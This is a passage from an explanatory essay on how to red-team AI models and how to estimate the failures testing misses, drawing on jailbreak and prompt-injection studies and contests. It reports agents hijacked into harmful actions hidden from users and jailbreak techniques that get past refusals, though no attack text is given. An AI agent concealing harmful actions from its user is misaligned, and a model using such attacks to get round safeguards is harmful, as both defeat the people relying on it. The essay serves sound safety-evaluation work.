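A few studies come close to the right design. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) randomly assigned people to one of two tasks, but everyone used the same tool. The 11 professionals in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) worked unaided first and then with an assistant program, so practice could explain any improvement. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), people found significantly more failures in image-recognition systems with an adaptive tool than with a non-adaptive one, which is evidence about tools but only indirect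 evidence about planning.

### A list of abilities and two hours

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) includes a small experiment that comes closest to a controlled comparison. The paper introduced CheckList, a method of testing language software against a list of abilities, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events. The researchers divided 18 people with some training in the field into three equal groups. Everyone spent two hours testing the same small language model, which judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing.

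One group got no guidance beyond the task. A second got short descriptions of abilities worth testing, and a third got both the descriptions and a tool for generating many examples from a template.

| Average per tester | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

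The list alone produced more than 80% of the increase in bugs found. Testers without it mostly tried typos, vocabulary and synonyms, and never tested negation or the order of events.

The guided testers had to read their instructions within the two hours, so the comparison includes that time. It excludes the time the researchers spent writing the list, much as the first text-editor experiment excluded the hours spent designing test cases. But a team can reuse a list of abilities on the next model, which spreads the writing time over several models.

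The evidence is weak because each group had only six people, and the paper doesn't say whether they were assigned at random. Testers also graded the severity of their own bugs, although someone who had written no tests regraded them and got nearly the same totals. A bigger problem is that the researchers had already found this kind of model failing at most of the listed abilities, so the list directed testers to known weaknesses. The bugs were also ordinary mistakes. Testing a chatbot trained to refuse requires a way past the refusal, which a list of topics doesn't provide.

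The researchers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial product that rates the sentiment of text. The team had already tested the product extensively, but it found many previously unknown bugs during the session. There was no comparison group, so the team might have found some of those bugs in any five hours of further testing.

### Changing only the instructions

When the testers are AI models, researchers can change one part of a plan and keep everything else fixed. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) started from the instructions given to human testers in five real exercises, including the one Ganguli and colleagues ran. A model rewrote each set of instructions in nine versions, each naming one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks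 from each set and tried them on five targets, for 22,500 attacks in all.

When the instructions named only a broad area, such as physical harm, 18.3% of the attacks succeeded. Naming a subtype lowered the rate to 16.1%, and adding a specific harm within the subtype raised it to 17.3%. That increase came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, each added level of detail lowered the rate.

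A tester with broad instructions can pick the easiest request in the area being tested, so a higher success rate does not necessarily favour open-ended testing. A developer who needs to know whether a model will help with one particular weapon learns more from narrow instructions, even if they produce fewer successes.

Instructions that included examples had a higher success rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined harm had a lower one (15.1% against 18.7%). These two results are less reliable because Feffer and colleagues compared the five original exercises, which differed in many other ways, rather than adding or removing examples and definitions themselves.

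The study estimates that switching to another kind of harm typically changes the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and switching to another target model by about 1.31. So two teams can reach different conclusions about the same model largely because they told their testers to look for different things. The study measured success rates and didn't count failure modes. It also can't show how people would react to the same instructions, and it calls for experiments with human testers.

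### Crucible: automation mixed with persistence

The largest dataset on testing methods comes from Crucible, a public site run by the security company Dreadnode. In its challenges, users try to make a language model reveal a secret or misuse a system it is connected to. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days.

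Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. These rates are per user and challenge; fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

Automation isn't the same thing as structure, but the study does bear on whether systematic searching pays, if its comparison can be trusted.

One problem is that users chose their own method, and people who write programs to attack language models probably know more about the subject than those who don't. Only 347 of roughly 6,600 combinations of user and challenge involved automation.

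A less obvious problem is how the researchers decided which sessions were automated. They first labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. A trained classifier and two language models then refined the labels, but the classifier relied most on the number of requests. Someone who made four attempts and lost interest therefore counted as a manual failure.

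Manual sessions averaged eight attempts. The paper gives an average of 472.5 for automated sessions, but 868 sessions of that length would contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. Its other totals imply an average of about 72, still nine times the manual figure. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would have a 15% chance of at least one success, and a session of 72 would have a 77% chance. The difference in the number of attempts could therefore produce a gap of this size even if each automated attempt were no more likely to succeed than a manual one.

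The choice of challenges explains very little of the gap. Mulla and colleagues suspected that users automate more on hard challenges, which would distort the comparison. But weighting the manual success rate on each challenge by the number of users who automated it gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as the unweighted rate. The rest of the gap comes from some mixture of skill, persistence and the benefits of automation, and the published figures aren't enough to separate them.

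Users who only automated did better (76.9%) than those who combined automation with manual work (63.1%). Manual work may not have caused the difference, because many users in the second group may have found the challenge difficult and turned to a program only after failing by hand.

Manual users were faster when they succeeded, often by a factor of 5.2 according to the paper, although its median times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation give a factor of 7.7. The comparison favours manual work, as the researchers acknowledge, because someone who solves a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a program. It also leaves out everyone who never succeeded, so a method that solved only one challenge in ten, but did so within a minute, would look extremely fast.

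### Orderly test lists that miss the failures

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed collection of known attacks or with general-purpose attack programs on small budgets. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

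Two of the defences rearrange or mark the text a model reads to keep it on the user's task. Attacks from a standard static test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The researchers also held a contest in which over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other, with at least one success in every scenario. The static attacks did not succeed in any of these scenarios.

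The static tests had a scope, a set of tasks, a scoring rule and complete records, and anyone could repeat them. None of this structure helped, because a fixed list of attacks can't be adapted to the defence being tested. This is a reason not to fix the attacks in advance, but testing can still be planned, since a plan can set aside most of its budget for testers who explore.

The study provides little evidence about how quickly a defence can be broken. For each defence, the researchers chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work and gave it a great deal of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and explicitly did not try to measure how much effort it would take. A developer with one tester and a week might find far less. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand, so careless judging does not explain the high success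 rates.

Nasr and colleagues also say that expert humans routinely outperform existing automated attacks. This seems to contradict Crucible, but the two comparisons measure different things. Crucible's manual success rate is an average over all users, including the 41% who never solved a challenge. A contest result is what the best of several hundred people found, so the group can beat an automated attack even if most of its members wouldn't.

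### Matching queries instead of hours

In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a search program that starts from a curated set of prompts and alters them over many rounds. They compared it with four other methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and counted distinct vulnerabilities in six categories. Each method had the same number of queries, which removes Crucible's problem with persistence.

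| Method | Vulnerabilities | Categories reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 |
| Templates from public test sets | 18 | 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier attack program | 23 | 6 |
| New search program | 47 | 6 |

The table compares an automated search with a planned manual one, and none of these methods is ad hoc testing. The three experts followed a structured protocol, and the random prompts came from sentence patterns and short strings of words, unlike the prompts a person would write without constraints.

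Wei and colleagues say their program found vulnerabilities at 3.9 times the experts' rate. That figure is the program's 47 vulnerabilities divided by the experts' 12, and it doesn't compare their speeds because the study didn't match working hours. In computer time, the program's advantage was probably far larger, since it could test about 120 prompts a minute and reach its limit of 1,000 in under nine minutes. But computer time leaves out the hours people spent building the program, choosing its starting prompts and validating what it found.

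The counts also depend on a generous definition of a vulnerability. One featured case of "data exfiltration" involved realistic personal details that the model had made up, which may be undesirable but isn't a leak of anyone's data.

The program normally had to reach most of the categories and keep its prompts varied, and the most useful result here came from switching off these requirements. Without the coverage requirement, it found 44 vulnerabilities instead of 47, but in only two categories instead of six. Without the variety requirement, it found 39 in four categories. The coverage requirement therefore had little effect on the number of vulnerabilities found but a large effect on how many categories they came from. A program should reach more categories when it has to, but the size of the drop suggests how narrow a search can become without that requirement. The list of abilities in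 the CheckList experiment had a similar effect on people, more than doubling the number of abilities they tested.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, compared random and expert-guided searches for jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes a pool of 67 jailbreak techniques that testers can combine. The group tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on four models. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

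On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the experts' (77%). On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (1.8%) and 231 (46%). The experts' success rate was therefore about 12 times as high on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini. Neither search found any universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the techniques were all static, and Nasr's results are a reason not to conclude much when static attacks find nothing.

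The experts mostly reused a small set of effective techniques. They also did best in the areas where random search had done best, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five areas. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weak points that random search had already exposed, but didn't uncover different ones. The correlation makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because two attacks can succeed in the same area for different reasons. If the conclusion is right, the experts might have found almost no more failure modes than random search did, despite having far more successes.

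Random search was also cheap, costing about $58 to find one universal jailbreak on Grok and $278 on Gemini. A developer who only wants to know whether such jailbreaks exist may not need an expert for models this vulnerable.

### Contests and expert hours

Public contests combine structured and ad hoc testing. The organisers set the scenarios, scoring rules and record-keeping, and contestants try whatever attacks they like. Gray Swan, an AI-security company, has held several on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

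The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. They needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. In the 37 scenarios of the main rounds, they succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 and against Opus in 13.

Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Contestants often reused weaknesses they had already found, so this steady rise doesn't necessarily mean they were still discovering new ones at the end. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For several models, successes began to rise faster partway through the contest, probably because somebody had found an approach that others could reapply. Dziemian and colleagues identified five such families, and in four of them, one person had supplied every example.

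Skill varied greatly among contestants, as it had among Ganguli's crowdworkers. A contest's value may therefore depend more on whether it attracts a few exceptional people than on the total hours contestants spend. One of the strongest contestants on Gray Swan's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer, whom a company hiring security engineers would probably never have interviewed.

The choice of target model also matters. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had broken Opus worked 44–81% of the time on every other model in the contest. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Organisers who want findings that apply widely could offer larger prizes for breaking the hardest targets.

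CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that competitions are especially useful for testing models that already resist known static attacks. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, helped analyse the competition's data. The attacks go out of date, so Gray Swan repeats the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

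In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a $300,000 contest. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that contestants in the first contest, in September 2024, broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

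Government testers usually report hours instead of counts. The 40-fold rise in expert time in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applied only to certain categories of malicious request. Davies says his team still needs only about ten minutes for kinds of request that developers have worked on less. His team might also take 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's latest model and five hours for another's.

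Experts can also make more attempts per hour as their tools improve. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's testers using a custom program to send a model thousands of questions after it had refused. If the testers' tools improved between two measurements, the rise in expert hours understates how much harder the model has become to break.

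These figures can't be used to rank testing methods, because the institute doesn't report what the same experts would have found in the same time without a plan. They do show how much other factors affect the results. A tenfold difference between two companies' models would be much larger than any plausible difference between structured and ad hoc testing.

### What a fair trial would need

The airline could run such a trial on its own support assistant. It would freeze one version of the assistant, recruit testers with a range of experience, and give them a short skills test on a different system. It would then pair testers with similar scores and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair joined the structured group. Neither skill nor enthusiasm could then determine who used which method, as they may have on Crucible.

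An experiment comparing structured and ad hoc testing would give both groups the same tools, pay and total hours, including planning time. If a coordinator spent 40 hours drawing up a grid for 100 structured testers, the 100 ad hoc testers would share 40 extra hours, or 24 minutes each. A third group could use the finished grid without having the planning time counted toward its total. Comparing the two structured groups would show whether a plan is worth the time it takes on first use or only when a team reuses it.

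The ad hoc group would get a goal and a way to report failures, but no categories or quotas. It should be free to take notes and change direction, as real testers are, because forbidding this would handicap it.

The judges shouldn't know which group produced a finding, so someone would first have to remove clues from the transcripts, such as the name of a grid cell. The judges would then rerun each reported failure to check that it was real, and group the failures by cause. They couldn't group them using the structured group's own grid, because that would give that group an advantage on coverage. They could count the failures twice, once with strict rules for merging them and once with loose ones, to see whether the same method wins.

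Counting types of failure instead of individual failures can reverse which testing approach looks better. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), an automated tester reported 26 failures in a single 180-second run, but only five were real, and all five were of one type. Three simpler 60-second runs together reported seven failures, of which three were real, covering two types.

The main result would be the number of distinct failure modes each tester found. The organisers should also pool the findings, because a method is less useful to the airline if everyone who uses it finds the same five failure modes than if different people find different ones. Perez and colleagues thought manual and automated testing focus on different failure modes. The same may be true of structured and ad hoc testing, so the report should list the failure modes that only one group found.

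To measure the time to the first severe failure, the organisers would record what share of each group had found one after each hour. Averaging the times of only the testers who succeeded would repeat the flaw in Crucible's comparison of speeds.

The number of testers needed depends on the smallest difference the airline wants to detect. Suppose ad hoc testers find five failure modes each on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 failure modes, the trial would need about 16 testers in each group. Detecting a difference of one would take about 100 in each, although pairing testers by skill would reduce that somewhat. If testers worked in teams that divided up the grid, the trial would need a similar number of teams, which would cost far more.

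A trial large enough to detect a fairly small difference, with two groups of 100 people working eight hours each, would take 1,600 hours of testing. Researchers have already paid for about that much testing in the STAR study, whose testers spent 1,614 hours. The trial would also have the added cost of judging.

The same design would be much cheaper with AI models as testers. Every run can start from an identical copy of the model, so the organisers wouldn't need to balance differences in skill, and they could match computing costs instead of hours. Feffer's experiment already had most of the setup this trial needs, but it varied the wording of the instructions and didn't compare a full plan with none. A developer that relies mainly on automated testing would need this version of the trial, because a plan that helps people might not help a model, and vice versa.

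## What testing leaves undiscovered

A new version of the airline's assistant may still issue improper refunds even if 3,000 tests produce none. More often than not, 3,000 tests would miss a failure that occurs once in 5,000 uses.

To find how high the failure rate could plausibly be, assume that the tests are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of producing a failure. The chance that all *n* tests come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

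(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When no test fails, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of tests. For 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, and at that rate 10 million uses would produce about 10,000 improper refunds. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to ten improper refunds in 10 million uses would take 3 million clean tests.

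In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends that developers publish upper bounds on the failure rate, which are easy to calculate, instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs. For example, a clean result on AdvBench, a popular public set of 520 harmful requests, is compatible with a failure rate of one in 174.

### How far a clean result should shift opinion

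A team deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how much a clean result should change its mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the system is risky divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. The team multiplies its earlier odds that the system is risky by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. For *n* clean tests,

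likelihood ratio = [(1 − risky rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^*n*

In Kaur's main example, a risky system fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. The risky system is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, times as likely as the acceptable one to get through 520 prompts without a failure. A team that initially thought the two equally likely would therefore lower its estimate of the chance that the system is risky only from 50% to 44%. The evidence is weak partly because the two failure rates are so close. But even if an acceptable system never failed, the ratio would be 0.59 and the chance 37%.

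The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common failures. In this table, the acceptable rate is always half the risky one.

| Failure rate of a risky system | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the most that one result can shift belief on a fixed budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence of safety, so the ceiling depends on how many prompts the team can run. Kaur assumes a limit of 100,000, at which a clean result can't halve the odds that the system is unsafe if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Developers who need assurance about rarer failures would need another kind of evidence.

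Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security-testing company, but the algebra is short enough to check by hand, and it is correct. The paper concludes that for common failures, with rates such as 0.5% or 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is less impressive than it sounds, because at those rates a risky system would produce about three or five failures in 520 prompts. Seeing just one is therefore also evidence that the system is acceptable, as Kaur acknowledges later in the paper. The risky rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to count against the system and still be weaker evidence than a clean result.

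The more useful part of the paper extends the formula to human testers and attack programs. It replaces the two failure rates with the chances that a whole testing campaign succeeds against a risky system and against an acceptable one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, a failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.90, or one-ninth. In the 0.1% example, a team would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reach the same ratio.

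Now suppose another campaign also succeeds against 90% of risky systems, but against 85% of acceptable ones too. If it fails, the ratio is 0.10/0.15, or two-thirds, which is barely better than the 520 prompts. The two campaigns have the same attack success rate against risky systems, but the first is far better at telling risky and acceptable systems apart. AISI's testers, for example, have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, so the hours they needed to find another one are much better evidence of which system is safer than the fact that they found it.

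The percentages in these examples are illustrative, and measuring the real ones takes extra work. A team can estimate the first percentage by running its campaign on a system it knows is weak. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely have such systems but almost never report the results. The second percentage is harder to estimate because the team needs a system it already knows is acceptable.

### Learning from near misses

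After a single run, a prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 runs will probably look the same as one that never does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability of a harmful reply for each prompt and used the highest probabilities to forecast how the model would behave on many more prompts.

One study found that as the number of prompts grows, the negative logarithm of the worst prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase. Suppose that probability is one in a million for the worst of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. The negative natural logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 6.1 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, or a probability of 0.2%. For the worst of 100,000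 it gives 4.1, or 1.7%. None of the first 1,000 prompts would be likely to fail in testing, but extrapolating the trend predicts that a larger set will include one that fails regularly.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, the number Kaur assumes a team could run. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time across all the sample sizes they tried. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

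An error of up to tenfold is large, though the rule of three can leave a much wider range. But the method relies on only ten queries, so an unusual sample can skew its forecasts. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a proxy for the probability of useful instructions. The forecasts apply to more queries from the same source, not to an attacker who adapts.

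*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar forecasts that were reliable. It used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst of the other 70%, a much shorter extrapolation. Both methods forecast across different prompts, whereas Feng and colleagues forecast an attacker's success within *k* tries at the same goals.

### Testing as the discovery of species

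How often a team finds the same failures again can indicate how many it hasn't found. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a method for this from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest catches the common species many times, some rare ones once, and others not at all. If many species turn up only once, the ecologist has probably missed many more. Böhme treats each test as a captured insect and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species.

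The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will show something new is

*f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *n* is the number of tests. Suppose the airline runs 2,000 tests and gets 43 failures, which belong to 28 failure modes. It sees 18 of the modes once, six twice, three three times and one four times. The chance that the next test will reveal a new failure mode is then about 18/2,000, or 0.9%.

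This works because comparing the next test with the 2,000 already run is nearly the same as comparing each of those tests with the other 1,999. Eighteen of them produced a failure mode that no other test showed, so the next test has about an 18 in 2,000 chance of producing a new one.

The counts also allow a rough forecast. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives formulas for it. The number of undiscovered species, *f*₀, is about *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For the airline, that is 18²/12, or 27. The number of new ones it should expect in *m* more tests is

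*f*₀ × [1 − (1 − *f*₁/(*n* × *f*₀ + *f*₁))^*m*]

In another 2,000 tests, the airline should find about 13 new failure modes, and by then the chance that a test finds a new one will have fallen to about 0.5%.

The figure of 27 is less reliable than the 0.9%, because it includes failure modes too rare to have appeared in the sample. For example, in *STADS*, Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs at random, on an image-processing library and counted each path through the code as a species. After a day, the same approach estimated that the search was about 98% complete, which implies a total of roughly 5,200 paths, but by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392.

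The fuzzer never crashed the library that week. If Böhme had counted only crashes, the Good-Turing estimate would have been zero, as it always is when nothing has turned up exactly once. He avoided this by counting paths as species. An input that crashes the program would also be a new species, so the chance of finding a new crash is at most the chance of finding any new species.

A language model has no obvious equivalent of a path through the code. A team could instead group the model's answers by meaning, but the estimate would be unreliable if there were few answers. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) describe a model that gave 15 answers to the same question. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next answer would have a new meaning was 3 in 15, or 20%. One more or one fewer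 meaning that appeared only once would have changed the estimate by nearly seven percentage points.

The airline's 18 one-off failure modes are a firmer basis. If their number varies between samples as counts of rare events usually do, another 2,000 tests would probably find between about 10 and 26, giving an estimate between 0.5% and 1.3%. A guarantee that assumes nothing about how common each failure mode is would be far wider. One that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003, restated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), allows an error of 11 percentage points either way for 2,000 tests at 95% confidence, which is too large to be useful here.

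Sorting matters as well. If a strict reviewer decided that all 43 failures had different causes, the estimate would rise from 0.9% to 2.2%.

The estimate can also go wrong when one test reveals several new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the 100th test enters a part of the code that no earlier test had reached. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate becomes an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the tests that reach at least one such element. Only three of the 100 do, which gives 3%. The airline should likewise count conversations. If its 18 one-off failure modes came from 12 long conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation reveals something new is 0.6%.

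### The chance that a user meets an unknown defect

Böhme's estimate is about the tester's next input, but the airline cares more about its next customer. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction to people who try software before release. They divide the number of defects that exactly one person encountered by the number of people, and treat the result as an upper bound on the chance that a new user will encounter a defect nobody has encountered before.

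The estimate is an upper bound only on average. A defect that affects a fraction *p* of users adds *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) to the average estimate and slightly less, *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*, to the average true chance. In any one sample, the estimate can easily be too low. The researchers simulated 20 equally common defects and 25 users. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the samples. With 100 users, that share rose to 89%. A developer who wants a bound that holds 95% of the time has to add a margin for sampling error.

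The method doesn't require knowing how many defects exist or how people use the software, but it does assume that the people in the trial resemble later users and encounter defects independently of one another. The records also have to show how many people encountered each defect. Ordinary bug trackers don't show this, because developers merge repeated reports and many users never report anything. The records must also include people who had no trouble. In the researchers' simulation every user encounters a defect, but most real users don't. If the airline divided its 18 one-off failure modes by its 43 failures instead of its 2,000 tests, it would get 42%, which is the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, not the chance that the next customer will encounter a new kind of failure.

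Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the bound also covers defects hidden behind other defects, since nobody can reach a hidden defect without getting past the one in front of it. This is true of the software as tested, but repairs can change it. Suppose the assistant crashes whenever a customer attaches a file, and one customer in ten does. The trial will record that crash many times, so the crash adds nothing to the estimate. Once the airline fixes it, a tenth of its customers will reach features that nobody in the trial could use. The airline would then need new data, and the researchers claim only that each estimate is valid for the version people tried.

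The bound also gives every defect the same weight, whether it causes a spelling mistake or an improper refund. The researchers suggest weighting defects by severity in future work. Until then, a team can calculate the estimate separately for severe failures, though there will be fewer to count.

### When to stop

Testers often judge their progress by the time since their last discovery, which can be misleading. In Böhme's week of fuzzing, the expected wait for a new path grew from a minute and a half after 12 hours to 15 minutes after 24 hours. Over the same period, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path fell about ninefold, from 447 one-off paths in 63.6 million inputs to 95 in 124.8 million. Yet the last new path had come 18 minutes before the 12-hour mark and only 31 seconds before the 24-hour mark, which would have suggested that discoveries were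 speeding up.

Discoveries slow down in a fairly regular way. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two fuzzers on nearly 300 programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. They then compressed the recorded times to calculate what faster testing would have achieved, assuming that extra machines share their findings instantly. With 512 machines, a fuzzer would need less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that had taken one machine nearly six hours. But each additional vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines, often by about two.

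When some failures are vastly rarer than others, each doubling of the testing effort can bring a similar number of new ones within reach. For example, if one failure mode occurs once in 100 tests, the next once in 200, the next once in 400 and so on, each doubling adds about one. The pattern wouldn't hold if the remaining failures were all equally rare, or if only one remained, since doubling the effort would then nearly double the chance of finding it, at least at first.

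Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then rents 100 times as many and finds five more. By their rule, each further doubling of the number of machines should find about 0.75 bugs on average. (They give an attacker with twice as many machines about a 15% chance of finding one, but they seem to have left out a multiplication by five.) A company can therefore spend heavily on the same method and still leave bugs that an attacker with a slightly larger budget could find.

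Several practitioners whom Böhme and Falk consulted concluded that buying a better fuzzer may be wiser than buying more machines. One added that testing everything a little takes little effort and finds the easy bugs. For the airline, this means giving every important part of the system a short test before giving any part a long one. When discoveries slow down, it should consider a different kind of tester before paying the same ones to continue.

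A team can use the falling rate to decide when to stop testing. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of ending a test once it reaches fewer than ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes. The airline could base its threshold on money. If a test costs $5 to run and check, finding a new failure mode costs about $560 when each test has a 0.9% chance of revealing one, and about $1,100 after another 2,000 tests. It makes sense to continue as long as the next failure mode would probably cost the airline more than that if left in place. The calculation should include severe failures as well as typical ones, because a rare unauthorised payment could cost more than dozens of wrong answers about baggage.

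The choice of estimate can greatly affect when a team stops testing. On eight real programs, Lee and Böhme found that a tester who relied on the ordinary Good-Turing estimate would waste seven times as much time before stopping as one who used their corrected version.

If a team finds no failures, it can use Kaur's likelihood ratio to decide when to stop testing. The team should release the system when the chance that it is risky, multiplied by the harm of releasing a risky system, is less than the chance that it is acceptable, multiplied by the harm of a needless delay. Suppose a bad release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the team initially thinks the system is equally likely to be risky or acceptable. It then needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or lower. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure if a risky system fails on 1% of prompts, but 92,097 if it fails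 on 0.01%.

Such rules would at least let others inspect the decision. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme recalls meeting a company whose fuzzer was used in certifying the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was allowed. The individual security researcher decided, relying mostly on experience.

### Where the assumptions fail

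All these calculations treat tests as random draws from a fixed source, but good testers learn from earlier results. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. A fuzzer that builds on its earlier successes becomes more likely to find a given error as testing continues, so its past results can understate what it will find next. Ten minutes into the image-library test, Böhme forecast that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of the code's statements after 15 minutes. It reached 83.3% because it had found a way into a new part of the program.

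Human testers can change direction even more abruptly. After the Quarkslab team's first 129 attempts failed, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate. That bound may well have been correct for the class of requests they had tried, but the team then switched to another class and got a leak two attempts later.

Attempts by the same tester, or from the same template, also tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the airline's 3,000 clean tests are 25 variations on each of 120 templates, with a correlation of 0.1. Dividing by 3.4 leaves the equivalent of about 880 independent tests. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.34%, or 34,000 failures in 10 million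 uses. (Kaur notes that this is an approximation, and that a full analysis would model the correlation directly.)

The correction is larger when testers adapt each attempt to the last reply. Kaur counts each tester's whole series of attempts as a single trial. If 30 testers each make 100 attempts and every attempt fails, the airline has 30 trials, not 3,000. It can conclude with 95% confidence only that another tester of the same kind would have less than about a 10% chance of success.

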